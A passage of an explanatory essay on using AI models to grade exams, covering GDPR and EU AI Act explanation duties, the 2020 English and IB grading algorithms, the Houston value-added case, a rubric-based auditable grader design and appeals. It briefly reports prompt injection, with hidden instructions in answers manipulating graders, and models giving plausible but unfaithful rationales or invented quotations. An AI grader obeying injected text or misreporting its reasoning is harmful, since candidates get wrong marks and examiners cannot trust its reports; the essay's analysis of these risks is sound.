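The CJEU also suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how much different data would have changed the result. A board that tests its grader on rewritten essays could do this, for example by telling the candidate that a better ending raised the average mark from 19 to 21. That would be true whatever the grader's original rationale mentioned. It would not show that the essay deserved to lose two marks for its ending, but the candidate could then use the mark scheme to dispute the deduction.

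Having an examiner approve each grade might not exempt the board from these rules. According to Nagl, the CJEU held in 2023 that a score is itself an automated decision if someone else's decision draws strongly on it. If an examiner adopts the model's mark as given, the grade therefore risks counting as a solely automated decision. How much review would be enough is legally unsettled.

### The EU AI Act

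The EU's AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. Nagl describes the main duties. A provider must document the system, keep it accurate and protect it against manipulation. An institution that uses the system must keep logs, tell candidates about the system and assign oversight to competent people with the authority to intervene. Public universities must also assess its effects on fundamental rights before they first use it.

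These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU published the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that extended the deadlines, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports. The deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems is now 2 December 2027, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists education among the fields affected. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the provisions the EU did not postpone began to apply on 2 August 2026.

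Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations, gives the start date of this right as 2 August 2026, while Nagl lists the article among the duties that begin in December 2027. The later date seems more likely to matter in practice, because the right concerns high-risk systems and the rules that class a grader as high-risk apply only from that date. A cautious board would already be ready to answer such requests.

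Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, Article 86 applies even if a person makes the final decision. A board would probably have to tell a candidate, for example, that the model proposed 19, that an examiner read the essay without seeing that mark, and that the board confirmed the fail because the story's ending was undeveloped and its vocabulary narrow. The model's rationale could contribute to the reasons for the fail if an examiner had checked it and agreed. It could not describe the model's role in the decision, because the model is not normally given information about what the examiner did with its mark.

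Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck, in *XAI as Compliance and Design Strategy for Automated Grading Systems*, recommend coordinating the legal and technical work from the start of development. The requirements above support this advice. A board cannot explain afterwards who decided what unless it recorded this at the time, and it may be unable to say which principles a grader applied unless it designed the grader around them.

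### The grading algorithms of 2020

A faithful explanation can still fail to give candidates an acceptable reason for their grades. This happened in England in 2020, when the pandemic led the government to cancel A-levels, the exams that decide most university places. Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked teachers to give each student a grade and rank the students in each subject. A statistical model then predicted how many of each grade a school should receive in a subject, using the school's results over the previous three years and adjusting for differences in students' earlier attainment. Students were given those grades in the order their teachers had ranked them.

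If a school's history students had earned no A* grades in those years and its current group had earlier results similar to theirs, the model would probably predict no A* for the group, so the best student would not receive one however good they were. For very small groups, Ofqual used the teachers' grades instead. This tended to help private schools, which have smaller classes, because teachers' grades were generally higher than the model's.

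Ofqual published a technical report of more than 300 pages on results day, so anyone willing to read it could study the method. The model had lowered about 39% of the grades teachers proposed. Students protested, and four days later Ofqual replaced the model's grades with the teachers', except where the model's were higher.

The published explanation was faithful, and it made the objection easier to state. Students could see that their grades depended on how others had done at the same school in earlier years. This explained how a student's grade was produced, but gave no reason to think that the student's knowledge of history deserved it. The appeals process did not solve this problem, because it dealt mainly with errors in the school's data and gave students no way to show what they could do.

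The International Baccalaureate (IB), which runs an exam programme in schools around the world, had similar trouble that summer. It calculated grades from coursework marks, teachers' predictions and schools' past records but, unlike Ofqual, gave only a general description of its formula. Norway's data protection authority said it intended to order the IB to correct the grades because it objected to using schools' past results to grade individuals. The IB revised its method in August.

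*Trust or Mistrust in Algorithmic Grading* (2022), which uses the IB as its case, recommends explaining early what an algorithm is for and how it works. This gives critics time to get a bad method changed. But the English case suggests that people will still reject a published method once they see that it relies on something that should not count. Williamson cites the assessment researcher Paul Newton's argument that the public tolerates random marking errors better than bias, because people adopted exams partly to escape prejudice and favouritism. A grade that depends on a school's past results looks more like favouritism than random error.

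A grader that reads each candidate's own essay avoids the main grievance of 2020. That grievance would return if the board adjusted marks to keep each school close to its past results, even if the adjustment improved average accuracy.

### Secret scores in Houston

The school district in Houston, Texas, bought "value-added" scores from the software company SAS and used them in deciding which teachers to dismiss. These scores compare students' test results with results predicted from their earlier tests and attribute the difference to the teacher. SAS treated its code as a trade secret, so teachers could not find out how they had been scored or recalculate the scores themselves.

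In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal magistrate judge ruled on the district's request to end a lawsuit by the teachers' union. The judge rejected the union's claim that the scores were too unreliable for any rational employer to use, since American constitutional law lets a public body use quite imprecise methods. But the judge allowed the claim about secrecy to go to trial, because teachers with a protected interest in their jobs had no meaningful way to check whether the district was about to dismiss them over a mistake. The district accepted that mistakes could happen, and said it could not correct just one teacher's score because rerunning the analysis could change everybody else's.

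The parties settled before trial, so no court made a final decision on whether the scores were wrong or whether the district had violated the teachers' rights. The district agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores could not be verified.

Under the ruling, a method can be accurate enough to use and still be unacceptable because the people it affects cannot check what it did to them. Boards tend to treat accuracy and the ability to check results as a single question. The judge also suggested that if secrecy prevented a fair hearing, the district should drop the policy and SAS could keep its secrets. A board that rents a closed model therefore cannot defend a grade by saying that its supplier will not let anyone inspect it.

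Access to the code would help a candidate less than it would have helped the Houston teachers. With SAS's formula and the same data, the teachers could in principle have reproduced a score. Someone with a full copy of a language model would still struggle to say why an essay got 19, and a new run might return 20. The candidate would gain more from a record of the exact instructions, the model version, every mark the model gave and any changes people made to those marks.

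### A stated standard and a justified result

Nagl's review of research up to October 2026 considers what such a record should contain. It deals with exams in which law students write long answers applying the law to a set of facts. AI researchers usually judge a grader by how closely it agrees with human marks. Nagl proposes that a grading method must also apply a stated standard and justify its result.

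Agreement with human examiners is a weak test of an automated grader for law exams because the examiners disagree so much with one another. In one German study, 15 or 16 markers graded each of 15 scripts on an 18-point scale, and the highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.47 points apart on average. A legal problem can also have several defensible solutions. German law forbids examiners to mark a defensible, well-argued answer as wrong merely because it departs from the model solution. It also forbids them to penalise one error twice. If a candidate wrongly decides that a contract is invalid and then reasons properly from that, the examiner can deduct marks for the mistake but cannot treat each later step as a new mistake. An automated grader could agree closely with examiners on ordinary scripts and still break both rules on unusual ones.

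Nagl finds that a rubric written for the particular task does more than anything else to bring a model's marks closer to human ones. These are the clearest comparisons with a model that had no such guidance:

| Exam | Measure of agreement | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| German criminal law | Weighted kappa | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| German public law | Weighted kappa | 0.58 | 0.91 |
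| Four American law finals | Correlation | 0.66–0.80 | 0.78–0.93 |

For the German exams, the guidance included a sample solution and a grading scheme, and the scheme helped GPT-5 more. The public-law result comes from only 16 scripts, and the same additions made GPT-5.1 agree less with the human graders. A model given a rubric can also miss a disastrous error. In a Polish study of an exam for a procurement appeals board, a model with the official criteria and the correct analysis gave three AI-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The exam committee had failed all three, giving them 8 to 37 points.

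Nagl's case for rubrics rests on auditability as well as agreement. He calls grading auditable when people can check the standard, its application to each script and the final decision. His proposed design divides the rubric into small requirements. For each one, the model records whether the answer meets it and quotes the passage that earns the credit. Ordinary code checks that the quotation appears in the script and adds up the points. An examiner reads every script, forms a view before seeing the model's output, and decides the grade. If the model invents a quotation, that counts as a system failure and the candidate loses nothing.

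Checking a quotation in this way proves only that the passage exists. A candidate may state a rule to reject it, and an argument the candidate left out can't be quoted. The examiner still has to judge what the passage means and whether it deserves the points. But because code adds up the points, the board can truthfully say how the verdicts on individual requirements produced the model's total. That account is closer to the procedure "actually applied" than a paragraph written to accompany a single overall mark. The reason for each verdict remains hidden, and one general impression could still have produced them all.

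This design gives candidates more than German law requires, which is the essential reasons for a grade but not a reason for every point. Its main weakness is the lack of tests. Nagl found no study that checked whether automated graders credit defensible alternatives in law exams or avoid counting an error twice, and none that showed examiners correcting a confident mistake by the model. Instructions hidden in answers manipulated rubric-based graders in 56.9% of attacks on average. Nagl, who is building such a grader himself, concludes that the evidence supports using one to give practice feedback and assist examiners, but not to replace them in exams that count.

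### What an appeal needs

Suppose the candidate appeals their mark of 19 and the board sends only the model's rationale. The candidate might find a false statement in it, such as that the story has no dialogue. That is useful, but someone still has to decide the correct mark. A candidate who finds nothing wrong with the rationale may also deserve a higher mark, since a model can write plausible reasons for an incorrect one.

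A fresh human mark can correct both kinds of mistake, but on its own it doesn't help the candidate decide whether to appeal or what to argue. It also varies randomly. Suppose 500 candidates who deserve 19 all appeal, and examiners' marks for such essays average 19 with a standard deviation of 2. If the board accepted every new mark, about 154 candidates would pass by luck. Ofqual's existing rules for human marking limit this by requiring reviewers to correct errors but leave a reasonable mark alone, even if they would have given a different one.

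The rule that reviewers leave a reasonable mark alone is harder to defend when the first marker was a model. The rule rests on respect for a trained examiner's judgement, and Ofqual does not accept that AI exercises any. Universities in England and Wales have a similar problem. Their students can take complaints to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which by law cannot consider matters of academic judgement. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) argues that this protects universities only if an expert has looked at the work and formed a view. Whether anyone did so is a question of fact, which the adjudicator can investigate. If a lecturer merely signed off the model's mark, the university might lose the protection.

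German law is stricter. If a candidate makes a substantiated objection, the original examiners must reconsider the grade themselves, and written reasons cannot replace that reconsideration. Such reconsideration would be impossible if no examiner had evaluated the script.

An appeal therefore needs both reasons and a new human mark, and the mark should come first. In an experiment that Wonkhe describes, 1,339 Greek teachers reviewed student work with a deliberately wrong mark. When that mark was too harsh, the teachers' corrections fell short of the right mark by 22% more if the researchers had labelled it as an AI's than if they had labelled it as a colleague's. A board can avoid this by having the examiner mark the essay blind, and only then read the model's rationale and the candidate's objection. The examiner should then write the reasons for the grade that the board is prepared to defend.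 Those reasons do not have to match the model's, because the decision is now the examiner's.

The candidate should receive the original rationale before deciding whether to appeal, with a plain statement that a model wrote it and that it may not describe what produced the mark. Delaying its release would protect the board from awkward objections but disadvantage the candidate.

If 300 of the 10,000 candidates appealed, examiners could do all this for each of them at a small fraction of the cost of marking every essay. But the same fault may have affected candidates who never appeal. Nagl recommends that a board that finds a defect in its rubric correct it and regrade every script the defect could have affected. The same should apply to a defect in the model. If one appeal shows that the grader penalises stories told through letters, the board should find the other such stories and have examiners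 mark them too.
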